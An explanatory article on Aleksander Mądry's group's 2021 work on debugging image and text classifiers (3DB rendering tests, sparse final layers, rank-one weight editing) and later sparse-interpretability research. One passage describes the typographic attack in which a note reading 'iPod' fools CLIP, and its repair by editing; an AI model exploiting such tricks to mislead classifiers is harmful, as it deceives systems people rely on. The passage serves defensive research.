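# Aleksander Mądry's research on debugging and editing neural networks

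## What model debugging is, and how 3DB tests classifiers in simulated scenes (2021)

Aleksander Mądry is a professor of computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where his research group studies how machine-learning models fail. Between May 2021 and April 2022, the group published four papers on finding and repairing faults in trained neural networks. The papers cover tests of image classifiers in simulated 3D scenes, a sparse last layer that people can read, edits to a network's weights that change one of its rules, and the errors that arise when debugging tools black out parts of an image. Students, postdocs and outside collaborators led the work, and Mądry is the last author of all four papers.

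Mądry later headed OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses severe risks from the company's most capable models. In July 2024 OpenAI removed him from the post, as The Information's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* reported, and moved him to research on AI reasoning. He left OpenAI in May 2026 for a new venture on the economic effects of AI, according to AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, which summarizes a report by The Verge.

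A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a photo or a comment, to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network for photos does this by passing the pixel values through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and applies a simple nonlinear function. Just before the end, the network has reduced the photo to a list of numbers f₁, …, f_d, its deep features. The final layer turns these into a score for each class c,

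s_c = w_c1·f₁ + w_c2·f₂ + … + w_cd·f_d + b_c,

where the w's are that class's weights and b_c is a constant. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Nobody sets the weights by hand: training adjusts them little by little until the predictions fit a large set of labelled examples. For the image classifiers in these papers the standard source of examples is ImageNet, a dataset of labelled photos in 1,000 classes, with a separate validation set for measuring accuracy. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a small set of new examples.

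Many faults arise because training favours any pattern that fits the examples. If most cows in the training photos stand on grass, a network can reduce its errors by treating grass as evidence of a cow, and it may then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. The grass is a spurious correlation, a pattern that accompanies a class in the training data without being part of it. Accuracy on the validation photos will not reveal the problem if the cows there also stand on grass. Researchers can test for it with a counterfactual, a copy of an input changed in one respect. For example, they can replace the grass with sand, keep the cow the same, and see whether the prediction changes.

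Model debugging means finding out where and why a trained model goes wrong, without trying to explain everything it does. Even ResNet-18, a small image network from 2015, has more than eleven million weights, and nobody has a full account of what they compute. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) point out in *3DB* that explanations of single predictions can be fragile or can mislead about the model's general behaviour, and that explanations in terms of human concepts may lack a causal link to the features the model uses. A claim like "this classifier fails on mugs when the inside is visible" is narrower, but anyone can check it with more pictures of mugs.

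### How 3DB works

3DB is a software package for producing and testing such claims about vision models. Mądry's group released it with Microsoft Research in June 2021. It is the easiest of the group's four methods to follow because it does not require looking inside the network. The user gives the model rendered scenes and studies how its predictions depend on them.

Researchers already knew that image classifiers are sensitive to unusual poses, misleading backgrounds and odd textures, but each finding had required its own tools and a good deal of manual work. The blog post *3DB* describes the group's earlier study of backgrounds, in which they cut objects out of photos, pasted them onto other photos, and removed by hand the images where the cutting had failed. Even the successful images had visible artifacts. A renderer avoids most of these problems because it draws the whole image from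 a description of the scene. The user can create a counterfactual image by changing one item in the description and keeping everything else the same.

An experiment has five steps. During setup, the user collects 3D meshes (surface models) of objects the classifier should recognise, and environments to put them in. Many of the environments are HDRI files, panoramic images that also record how much light arrives from each direction, so the renderer can light the object to match its surroundings.

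The user then defines a search space from transformations that Leclerc and colleagues call controls. Some controls modify the scene before rendering by rotating or moving the object, changing the camera's zoom, or replacing a surface's material. Others modify the rendered image, for instance by adding the blur and noise used in standard corruption tests. 3DB includes more than ten types of control, and users can add their own by writing a function that takes a 3D scene and some parameters and returns a new scene.

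Controls can be combined freely, so there are soon too many possible scenes to render them all. In the third step, 3DB therefore searches the scenes using a policy that the user chooses. A grid search tries every combination of chosen values, while a random search draws a sample. 3DB renders each selected scene in Blender, an open-source 3D graphics package, and records the model's response. Rendering takes the most time. One image with a complex background took about 15 seconds, and the team had to spread the work over many processors to reach roughly 100 images per second.

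The fourth step is loading the model, which must happen before the search can run. 3DB supports any image classifier written in PyTorch, a common software library, as well as object detectors, which both locate and name the objects in a picture. According to Microsoft's *3DB*, a short account of the project, a single configuration file specifies the model, the renderer and the transformations. The fifth step is analysis. A dashboard reads the logs and displays the scenes and transformations that caused failures, the results for each object, and averages over all objects and environments.

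In their experiments, Leclerc and colleagues mostly measured how often a model fails as ordinary properties of a scene vary, which is closer to measuring its average behaviour. This differs from the better-known search for adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes computed to cause the worst possible error.

### Backgrounds, textures and viewpoints

All the experiments used one classifier, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, which correctly classified 69.8% of the validation photos. The team obtained 3D models for 16 ImageNet classes and first tested the classifier on renderings of them in a simple pose on a plain white background. Leclerc and colleagues describe the resulting accuracy as reasonable, but it was low for some objects. The classifier recognised the baseball and the lemon in 100% of the renderings, compared with 66.0% and 76.0% of the ImageNet photos of those classes.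 It recognised the bowl in only 17.5% of renderings, compared with 84.0% of photos, and the coffee mug in 13.4%, compared with 42.0%.

These gaps could come from the choice of objects rather than poor rendering. The ImageNet figure averages over photos of many different mugs, while the simulated figure is for a single mug, which may be hard to classify. Either way, results for the simulated mug may not hold for mugs in general.

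To study backgrounds, the team placed the objects in 20 environments at random positions, orientations and scales. Accuracy depended much more on the background for the orange and the lemon than for the tennis ball. In some environments, accuracy was low for nearly every object, and average accuracy on a grey pier was a fifth of that in a factory yard. The team then tested the mug alone in 408 environments. Accuracy was highest with backgrounds tagged with terms such as "skies", "field" and "mountain", and lowest with those tagged "indoor", "city" and "building". Earlier findings on spurious correlations would suggest the reverse, since mugs are usually indoors.

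Leclerc and colleagues propose clutter as the explanation. They measured a background's complexity by running an edge-detection filter over it and averaging the pixel values of the result, and found that accuracy fell as complexity rose. The *3DB* post reports the same pattern with a cruder measure, the background's JPEG file size. In some places the model named things that were not there. Its second most frequent prediction was "birdhouse" for the mug at a pond and "traffic light" for the mug on a sidewalk. So context does seem to matter, though more as a distraction than as a help. But an HDRI environment also lights the object, so changing the background changes the light on the mug, and the correlation with clutter does not separate the two effects.

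Combining two controls revealed failures that testing either one alone would have missed. The classifier was generally very accurate on the orange at twofold zoom, but failed at that zoom in one well-lit mountain landscape.

The texture experiment repeated a known result under more realistic conditions. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues blended photos so that, for example, a cat had an elephant's skin. People went by the shape and answered "cat", while networks trained on ImageNet typically went by the texture and answered "elephant". But the blended images looked artificial, and the texture often spilled into the background. With 3DB the team could wrap an animal skin around an object without changing the rest of the scene. They report using seven skins (cow, crocodile, elephant, leopard, snake, tiger and zebra) on eight objects, for 56 combinations, but they list ten objects.

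Swapping the texture reduced accuracy by 90 to 95% on images that the classifier had got right with the original texture, whichever skin was used. The wrong answers usually fitted the texture better than the shape, which suggests that the classifier was not simply confused by strange surfaces. It consistently classified mugs in zebra skin as zebras, but it classified mugs in crocodile skin as turtles or other reptiles, or as unrelated things such as trash cans. The pitcher was an exception, since its most common label over all textures was "vase". Leclerc and colleagues suggest that vases in the training photos vary so much in texture that the network had to rely on their shape.

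Turning or tilting the object also lowered accuracy, only slightly for balls but considerably for irregular objects such as the drill. Accuracy depended too on how large the object appeared in the frame.

### The coffee mug, from heatmap to test

None of the results so far was entirely new. The mug example better demonstrates what 3DB adds, because the team formed a hypothesis to explain a puzzling observation, then ran an experiment that could have refuted it.

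With each picture 3DB can save a UV map, a record of which point on the object's surface each pixel shows. For any point on the mug, Leclerc and colleagues could then take all the renderings in which that point was visible and compute the share that the classifier got right. Painted back onto the mug, these shares form a heatmap. Three patterns stood out, as the *3DB* post reports. Accuracy was lower when the side opposite the handle was in view, higher when the bottom rim was visible, and lowest when the inside of the mug was visible. (The code for this heatmap is lenient, and accepts "cup" as well as "coffee mug".)

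The group checked the first two patterns against ImageNet's validation photos of mugs. The same classifier did worse on these real photos when the handle was out of sight, and also at higher camera angles, which hide the bottom rim. The remaining pattern concerned the inside of the mug. The team noticed that mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, whereas the simulated mug was empty, so the classifier may have come to rely on the coffee.

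To find out, they wrote a new control that fills the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee, and ran a grid search over mixtures at viewpoints from which the inside was visible. The prediction stayed the same across all mixtures at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. "Coffee mug" was most likely when the mug held coffee. Adding water shifted predictions towards "bucket", and adding milk shifted them towards "cup" or "pill bottle". The experiment took one author less than a day, from hypothesis to finished plots.

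Only the liquid changed at each fixed viewpoint, so it must have caused the changes in prediction. The 20.7% figure needs careful interpretation, because a viewpoint counts as stable only if the label stays the same for every mixture. The classifier was also weak on this mug, so in many views several classes may have had similar scores, and a small change could then alter the prediction. A switch from "coffee mug" to "cup" also makes a viewpoint unstable, though it is barely a mistake.

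The experiment doesn't show why coffee helps. One plausible cause is that people often photograph mugs with coffee in them, but a dark surface might also make the mug's opening easier to pick out, regardless of the training photos. It would be interesting to compare coffee with another dark liquid, such as ink.

### From the renderings to a real room

These results would be of limited use if the simulation caused the failures. A renderer gets reflections and materials slightly wrong, and a classifier might react to those errors rather than to the pose or background. The team therefore rebuilt some of its scenes physically.

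They began with a studio room and a 3D model that reproduced its geometry, materials and lighting. They also gathered eight objects, according to the *3DB* post, for which they had closely matching 3D models. Some models came from YCB, a collection of household objects for robotics research, and the team made others by scanning objects they bought. They adjusted the surface textures by hand because scanning does not capture how metallic or reflective a surface is.

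3DB then searched over realistic positions and orientations in the simulated room. For each object, Leclerc and colleagues selected five renderings that the ResNet-18 had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified, for a total of 80 scenes. They placed the real object to match each rendering and photographed it with a handheld iPhone 12 Pro, using a custom app that overlaid a translucent copy of the rendering on the camera's view to help them align the two. They then ran the same classifier on the photos. It was right on both the photo and the rendering, or wrong on both, in 85% of the scenes, or about 68 of the 80.

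Whether 85% is a lot depends on what chance would produce, and the choice of five and five settles that. Suppose the renderings carried no information about the photos, and the classifier got a share p of the photos right. It would agree with the correct renderings at a rate of p and with the incorrect ones at a rate of 1 − p. As each kind makes up half of the scenes, the expected agreement is

½·p + ½·(1 − p) = ½,

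whatever p is. An unbalanced selection would have been far less informative. If a classifier fails on 90% of both the renderings and the photos, the two will agree 82% of the time by pure chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Measured from the 50% baseline, the observed result covers 70% of the distance to perfect agreement.

With 80 photos, a standard 95% interval for the agreement rate runs from about 76% to 91%, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because the photos come in groups of ten per object. Agreement was better for the bowl, the mug and the sandal than for metallic objects such as the hammer and the drill. Leclerc and colleagues suspect that more precise textures would help with the metallic objects, but say a larger study is needed to verify this. The measure compares only whether the model was right, so a drill that the model mislabels one way in the simulated image and another way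 in the photo still counts as agreement.

More importantly, the physical scenes varied only the object's position and orientation, all in one room. The team did not photograph a real mug covered in zebra skin, placed in the 408 landscapes, or filled with milk. The 85% is good evidence that failures due to pose carry over to real photos, but the evidence for textures, backgrounds and liquids is indirect. The texture result agrees with the earlier work on blended photos, while only the simulation supports the effect of the liquid.

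3DB also needs an accurate 3D model of every new object, and its scenes of a single object in front of a panorama are much simpler than a crowded street. These limits matter less in fields where people already build detailed simulations, such as robotics. Robotics researchers now have collections of more than 200,000 simulated indoor scenes for testing the software that controls robots. Their results in simulation should also track results in the real world, which is the requirement the studio room was meant to meet.

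The numbers also cover only one small network from 2015, tested on 16 of its 1,000 classes, so they don't describe today's image models. The newer models that answer questions about images in ordinary language have different architectures and far more training data. Finding out whether they still mistake a zebra-skinned mug for a zebra would require a new run with one of them loaded at the fourth step.

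## How a sparse final layer makes a network easier to inspect (2021)

The coffee experiment showed that the liquid in the mug changed the classifier's prediction, but not which features inside the network responded to it. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) examine how a network uses its internal features, but only in the final layer. Since that layer is a weighted sum of deep features, a person can in principle read off which features count towards a class, and by how much.

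A dense final layer has too many weights to read. ResNet-50, the image network in these experiments, computes 2,048 deep features, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the final layer has 2,048,000 weights. Wong and colleagues discard this layer, freeze the rest of the network, and fit a sparse layer to the same features. The sparse layer has about 20,000 nonzero weights, 1% of the original number, so someone checking a single class has about 20 features to examine instead of 2,048.

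### Fitting the layer

One could simply delete the smallest weights of the dense layer, but statisticians have better methods for linear models. Wong and colleagues chose the elastic net, which penalises weights while fitting them. They first rescale every feature to have mean zero and variance one, then look for the weights that minimise

(1/N)·Σᵢ Lᵢ + λ·R(w), where R(w) = α·Σ|w| + ½·(1 − α)·Σw².

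Here N is the number of training examples and Lᵢ is the error on example i. For a classifier, Lᵢ is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The sums in R run over all the layer's weights. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α, between 0 and 1, divides it between the weights' absolute values and their squares.

The absolute part of the penalty makes some weights exactly zero because it pulls just as strongly on small weights as on large ones. A weight therefore becomes nonzero only if doing so reduces the error faster than it raises the penalty. The squared part's pull weakens as a weight shrinks, so it makes weights small but almost never exactly zero.

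The squared part is still useful, for example when two features are identical. If f₁ and f₂ always have the same value, the predictions depend only on the sum of their weights, say w₁ + w₂ = s with s positive. The absolute penalty is s for every split into non-negative weights, so it is the same for (s, 0), (0, s) and anything in between. The squared penalty is smallest for an equal split, where it is (s/2)² + (s/2)² = s²/2, compared with s² + 0² = s² when one feature has all the weight. With α = 0.99, the value in the group's timing tests, R is 0.99s + 0.005s² if one feature has all the weight and 0.99s + 0.0025s² if they share it equally. The elastic net therefore has a single best solution, which gives both features equal weight. An arbitrary choice of one feature would suggest to someone debugging the network that the other was irrelevant.

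The solver computes a regularization path, a series of layers for decreasing values of λ, because no single value suits every purpose. It starts at the value where every weight is zero and descends in 100 steps to a thousandth of that value, using each solution as the starting point for the next. The user picks a layer from the path. For most of their experiments, Wong and colleagues took the sparsest one whose accuracy on held-out data was within 5% of the best. The order in which features enter the path also gives a rough ranking of their usefulness.

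Existing software could not do this for ImageNet. The standard program, glmnet, adjusts one weight at a time, which is hard to run in parallel on a graphics card. The group's solver, GLM-SAGA, estimates the gradient (how the error would change with each weight) from a small batch of examples and corrects the estimate with gradients stored from earlier steps. After each step, it shrinks every weight and sets those that fall below a threshold to zero.

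A full gradient for each ImageNet photo would contain about two million numbers, and there are more than a million photos. But in a linear layer, the gradient is just the photo's features multiplied by the error in each class score. The features are already stored, so the solver needs to store only 1,000 errors per photo, and the table of errors fits on one graphics card. With this shortcut, the usual proof of fast convergence no longer strictly applies, but Wong and colleagues found that the method still converged well in practice.

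They compared the two programs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. With 1,000 examples, glmnet took 2 minutes and GLM-SAGA took 9. With all 50,000, glmnet took 776 minutes and GLM-SAGA took 33. One ran on an ordinary processor and the other on a graphics card, so we can't tell from these times how much of the difference came from the algorithm and how much from the hardware. The complete ImageNet path took about six hours.

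### What the largest weights leave out

A quicker alternative is to read only the largest weights of the dense layer. To test this, Wong and colleagues measured accuracy with all the features, with only those that had the largest weights (ten for photos, five for text), and with only the rest. The table gives the accuracies in per cent for ImageNet and for a sentiment task, in which BERT, a language network, labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The "robust" network is a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples.

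| Task | Final layer | All features | Largest weights only | Remainder only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | dense | 74.03 | 58.46 | 55.22 |
| ImageNet, standard | sparse | 72.24 | 69.78 | 10.84 |
| ImageNet, robust | dense | 61.23 | 28.99 | 34.65 |
| ImageNet, robust | sparse | 59.99 | 45.82 | 19.83 |
| Sentiment | dense | 91.51 | 53.10 | 91.28 |
| Sentiment | sparse | 90.37 | 90.37 | 50.92 |

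In the standard ImageNet network, the ten largest weights of the dense layer give 58% accuracy, but the remaining weights do almost as well. A person who read only those ten would miss features that give most of the layer's accuracy on their own. The sentiment classifier is an extreme case, since its five largest weights are nearly useless by themselves and removing them barely lowers accuracy. With a sparse layer, the top features account for most of the accuracy.

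The exceptions include the robust network, which loses 14 points when its sparse layer has only the top ten features, and some of the group's comment-classification tasks, where the top five features of the sparse layer score exactly 50%, which is chance. A score of exactly 50% on a balanced test suggests that the model gave every comment the same label. That could happen because the layer's constant term no longer suits the few features left, so these scores may exaggerate how much information was lost.

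Sparsity also reduces accuracy more on some tasks than on ImageNet. On a dataset of ten kinds of scene, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 77.4%. Wong and colleagues mention that a sparse layer can improve toxic-comment classifiers, but the layers they selected did so on only one of twelve such tasks, detecting insults, where accuracy rose from 72.7% to 77.1%.

### Can people predict what the model will do?

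A short list of features helps only if people can understand the features. To display an image feature, the group used feature visualization, which adjusts the pixels of an image to maximize the feature's value. They also used LIME, a tool that scores the parts of an input by switching them on and off. For text, they averaged each word's LIME scores over many sentences and showed the highest-scoring words in a word cloud.

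They then tested people's understanding on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each task concerned one ImageNet class, but the workers weren't told which. They saw visualizations of five randomly chosen features with substantial weights for that class, along with the weights, and picked which of three photos matched them best. The correct answer was the photo to which the model assigned the highest probability for the class, whether or not the photo belonged to it. Each type of layer had 1,000 tasks covering 100 classes, and five workers attempted each task.

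Workers chose correctly in 63.0% of the tasks for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the dense layer; guessing would give 33.3%. With the sparse layer, they were right 72.2% of the time when the correct photo showed the class and 57.3% when it showed something else, so they were to some extent predicting the model's behaviour and not just recognising an object.

Part of the gap probably comes from how much of each layer's decision five features can represent. The sparse layer in this study used 39 features per class on average, so five were a fair sample, while five features from a dense layer may represent little of its decision. That is a disadvantage of dense layers, since nobody can look at 2,048 pictures, but it doesn't mean the sparse layer's individual features are clearer.

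The study also used the robust network. Wong and colleagues chose adversarially trained networks for the main figures because feature visualizations of standard networks are often hard to read, while the features of adversarially trained ones tend to look more like things people recognise. These networks are less accurate, at 61.2% on ImageNet against 74.0% for standard networks. The 63% result is therefore weak evidence of how well people would understand an ordinary network with a sparse layer.

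### Finding biases, counterfactuals and causes of error

One debugging example was Toxic-BERT, a classifier of online comments known to treat mentions of identity groups as signs of toxicity. A sparse final layer made this problem easy to see. Words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the word clouds for the features that counted towards "toxic", compared with 7.5% for the ten features with the largest weights in the dense layer.

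Developers had trained a second model, Debiased-BERT, to remove this bias. Its sparse layer no longer used identity words as evidence of toxicity, but these words made up 43% of the word clouds for features that counted towards "non-toxic", so the model had apparently learned the opposite bias. Wong and colleagues checked this by adding the word "christianity" to the end of toxic sentences that the sparse model had labelled correctly. The label changed to non-toxic 74.4% of the time.

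The test is simple and effective, although a comparison with a neutral word would have made it stronger. Without one, it's hard to know how many labels would have changed after adding any unexpected word. In the three examples the group printed, the toxicity score started at 0.51 or 0.52, barely above the threshold of 0.5, so a small drop was enough to change the label.

Because photos have no words to count, the group asked workers to describe what highly activating images from two classes had in common, and whether the pattern belonged to the objects or their surroundings. Workers identified the pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer. Some patterns were spurious correlations, such as a chain-link fence for "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel".

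The researchers also used these descriptions to build counterfactuals. When they pasted water into photos of other classes, the sparse model classified them as snorkels. For the sentiment classifier, they automated the procedure by picking a feature that supported the current label, finding a word in the sentence that activated it in that direction, and replacing the word with one that pushed the feature the other way. For example, changing "likable" to "irritating" lowered one sentence's positive score from 0.73 to 0.34. Such swaps changed the label 73.1% of the time with the sparse layer and 52.2% with the dense one, which shows that the features picked from the sparse layer more often affect the prediction. The flips are not faults in the classifier, since a change like "likable" to "irritating" should alter the sentiment.

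The last use is tracing errors. Suppose a model predicts class p for a photo whose correct class is l. The contribution of feature i to the mistake is

γᵢ = (w_pi − w_li)·fᵢ,

the amount by which it raises the score of the wrong class relative to the right one. In over 30% of the sparse model's ImageNet errors, setting a single feature to zero was enough to restore the correct label. For the robust network the figure was 26%, or 5,673 photos. Workers who saw some of these photos without any class names said in 70.7% of cases that the offending feature matched the photo, compared with 16.6% for a random feature. In one case, red tips led the model astray on a photo, and Wong and colleagues suggest adding training photos of maracas without them.

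Zeroing a feature in this way diagnoses an error but does not repair the network. Finding the feature requires knowing the correct label, and zeroing it for every photo would damage predictions that rightly depend on it.

### Do the findings apply to the original network?

One objection to all these results is that the sparse layer has new weights, so its faults may not be those of the original network. The sparse layer receives the same features as the original final layer, and their accuracies are often close, but two models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. Wong and colleagues do not report how often the two layers agree on individual inputs.

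Their best evidence on the question comes from the toxicity test. The original Debiased-BERT labelled 62.2% of the same sentences non-toxic when "christianity" was added to them. The sparse layer had revealed a weakness that the original shared to a lesser degree, but that was hard to notice in its dense weights. The evidence from photos is weaker, because adding a fence or water consistently fooled the sparse model but fooled the dense one only "in some cases".

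A finding from the sparse layer is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test directly on the original network, as the group did with "christianity". The objection does not apply if developers deploy the sparse model itself, though its accuracy on ImageNet is 1.8 points lower.

A sparse final layer can show that feature 812, say, counts towards "snorkel", but people still have to guess from a few pictures what the feature detects, and it may respond to several unrelated things. The many layers that compute the feature are as opaque as before.

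### Replacing features with named concepts

Later researchers tried to solve this problem by giving the final layer inputs that already have names. A concept bottleneck model first estimates whether a photo contains concepts such as "striped wings", then predicts the class from those estimates with a linear layer. Several such models use the group's solver, GLM-SAGA, to fit that layer. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes using it with α = 0.99 and 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, and *Show and Tell* (2025) describes the same solver and penalty for concepts located within the image. *Take 5* (2023) keeps unnamed features, selecting a few with GLM-SAGA and then fine-tuning them to suit the sparse layer. That may give a better classifier, but it changes the features, so the result is less useful for diagnosing the original network.

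The names given to concepts can be misleading, however. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved that a dense final layer can reproduce any linear classifier exactly even if the "concepts" are random mixtures of the deep features, because it can undo the mixing as long as there are at least as many concepts as features. High accuracy is then no evidence that the concepts mean anything. Sparsity makes this much harder. With about five concepts per class, random concepts reached only 41.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 73.2% for the concepts Srivastava and colleagues had trained.

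They also repeated the test of reading only the largest weights on photos of birds. Keeping only the top five concepts per class changed between 49% and 98% of the decisions of three earlier models whose sparsity they had not controlled. It changed 0.12% of their own model's decisions, which is unsurprising because that model already used only about five concepts per class.

But sparsity is not a complete safeguard. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that VLG-CBM could nearly match the original network on bird photos even when its concepts were random words and each prediction used only one or two of them. The method had labelled each concept only on photos of the classes it belonged to, so learning a concept was almost the same as learning the class.

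De Santis and colleagues instead extract concepts from the network with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the deep features as combinations of a few items from a large learned dictionary. A multimodal language model names the items and labels example photos, and GLM-SAGA fits the final layer. On ImageNet this reached 72.2% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for the original network, and about five concepts accounted for most of each class score. When the model misdiagnosed one skin lesion, zeroing a single concept corrected the error, much as in the 2021 experiments. The old limitation still applies one step earlier, though. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction of the concepts "remains a black-box".

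### Making the whole network sparse

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) went further in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, making every layer sparse so that people can follow a computation from input to output. They worked at OpenAI with small language models trained on Python code, and they cite the 2021 paper among earlier work on sparsity. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. The features themselves develop under this constraint, unlike with the elastic net, which is applied to a frozen network.

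To measure the benefit, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance, leaving a "circuit" of connected parts. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models of similar ability. The quotation-mark circuit needed only nine connections.

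One of their circuits tracked the nesting depth of lists by averaging a signal over the preceding text. They inferred that a long list would dilute the signal and cause errors, and the full sparse model did fail in this way. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way, which supports the inference much as the original Debiased-BERT's behavior supported the finding about "christianity".

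Weight-sparse models need far more than six hours on a graphics card. They take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) therefore suggests extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models as one way forward. In early experiments, the team trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal values. When the team changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became more likely to produce the other mark.

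A circuit is what remains of a model after heavy pruning, so studying one again raises the worry of studying the wrong model. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori reproduced the finding of smaller circuits on most of his tasks, but he found that pruning could produce a circuit even for a nonsensical task, predicting "when" after sentences about women and "is" after sentences about men. That circuit had about 30 parts and was over 95% accurate. Other circuits behaved quite differently from the full model on slightly unfamiliar sentences. Drori blames the pruning method and leaves open whether weight-sparse training itself is promising.

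Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights instead of circuits. They remove one weight at a time, have a language model write a short rule for when the removal matters, and check the rule on new text. Rules held up for only about 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, but that was far more than the 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones.

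Limiting the number of active neurons may be better than limiting the number of weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main processing block to be active at once. A language model described what each of 100 neurons responded to, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new text. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well and 66.7% for neurons in a dense model of the same width.

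## How a classifier's rules are edited in its weights (2021)

The usual way to fix a faulty rule in a network is to collect photos that contradict it and fine-tune on them. Such photos can be hard to find (cows on beaches, for example), and fine-tuning may not remove the rule. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that changes the weights of one layer directly and can work from a single example. The paper uses "prediction rule" to mean that the prediction depends on some concept in the input, such as "road" counting towards "car".

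### A layer as a store of associations

The method comes from *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which treated a layer of an image-generating network as a store of associations between keys and values. At each location in the image, the layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers called the key k, by its weights W to produce the value v = Wk. Objects of the same kind tend to produce similar keys in different images, so assigning a new value to one key changes that kind of object wherever it appears. One such change made a network that generates images of churches produce towers with treetops growing out of them.

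Suppose the layer should return a new value v* for the key k*. Many weight matrices would do this. Bau and colleagues choose the one that least disturbs the associations already stored, measured by squared error:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

W holds the old weights and W′ the new ones. C is the sum of kkᵀ over the keys k that the layer normally receives, so it reflects which directions are common among them, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row. Λ is the gap between the output we want and the output we have, v* − Wk*, divided by a number that makes W′k* equal v* exactly. A column times a row gives a matrix whose rows are all multiples of one another. Such a matrix has rank one, which is why the method is called rank-one editing.

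The formula also gives the side effects. For any other key k, the output changes by

W′k − Wk = (v* − Wk*) · (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

All outputs therefore move along the same line, and the fraction determines how far each one moves. The fraction is 1 for k* itself and 0 for a key that does not overlap with k*.

A case with two numbers per key makes this concrete. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that the layer returns every key unchanged, and remap the key (1, 0) to (0, 1). The gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the new matrix is

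W′ = [0 0; 1 1],

with the semicolon separating the rows. The key (1, 0) now gives (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1) still gives (0, 1), because it is at right angles to the edited key. But (0.6, 0.8), which shares a component of 0.6 with the edited key, moves by 0.6 × (−1, 1) and gives (0, 1.4). If (1, 0) stood for snow and (0.6, 0.8) for a white van, an edit meant for snow would also change how the network processes white vans.

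C reduces this damage for common keys but increases it for rare ones. Suppose the layer receives (0.6, 0.8) nine times as often as either (1, 0) or (0, 1). After the same remapping, (0.6, 0.8) gives about (0.51, 0.89), much closer to its old output. But (0, 1), which the simpler edit did not change, now gives about (0.64, 0.36). Keys in real layers are much longer, with 512 numbers each in one of Bau and colleagues' examples. Still, at most 512 such keys can be at right angles to one another, so if a network distinguishes more concepts than that, some of their keys must overlap.

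### From generators to classifiers

Santurkar and colleagues start an edit from an exemplar, which pairs an image with a copy in which one concept is altered, for example a car and the same car with wooden wheels. The keys are the altered image's activations just before the chosen layer, and the values are the original image's activations just after it. The edited layer then gives a wooden wheel roughly the output it used to give an ordinary one, so the unchanged later layers process both alike. The method does not use the label "car", so in principle the edit should also help with trucks and scooters that have wooden wheels.

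In a real layer, the concept covers several locations and supplies several keys, so the group uses the main direction among them in place of k*. The layer also rescales the result and applies a nonlinear function after multiplying by W, so Λ has no closed formula. The group keeps the direction fixed and finds Λ by gradient descent, which takes a little over a minute.

They first tried this on two practical problems, using a single exemplar for each. One was recognising vehicles on snowy roads. They took a photo of a police van, replaced the road with a snow texture, and used this exemplar to map "snowy road" to "road" in VGG16, an image network trained on ImageNet. They then tested the network on about 130 real Flickr photos from seven other classes, such as fire trucks and school buses. The edit reduced errors on several of these classes, while fine-tuning on the same exemplar did not help.

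An edit that makes a classifier treat snow like road could harm classes in which snow matters, such as "ski". The group checked the 246 ImageNet test photos that contained snow and found that accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three fewer photos classified correctly. That difference is too small to tell whether particular snow-related classes suffered.

The other problem was a weakness of CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with written class names. Gabriel Goh and colleagues had found that a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it could make CLIP classify household objects as iPods. Santurkar and colleagues reproduced the attack on six kinds of object, including a mug and a wine bottle, then edited the model to map the written word to a blank area. The edit removed all the errors, whether the exemplar was a photo of a labelled teapot or a picture of a can opener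 with the word typed onto it. Fine-tuning several layers removed most of them, but the model then associated "iPod" with "teapot", the label of the fine-tuning example, and became less accurate on photos of real iPods.

### A larger test with synthetic images

Six objects and 130 photos are not much evidence, so the group built a larger benchmark automatically. Existing segmentation models marked concepts such as "grass" or "wheel" in photos from ImageNet and Places365, a dataset of scenes, and a style-transfer program repainted those regions in one of eight styles, including snow, graffiti and wood. Each edit used exemplars from one randomly chosen class and was tested on images from every class containing the concept.

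The score counts only images that the model classified correctly before the repainting:

errors corrected = (N_pre − N_post) / N_pre,

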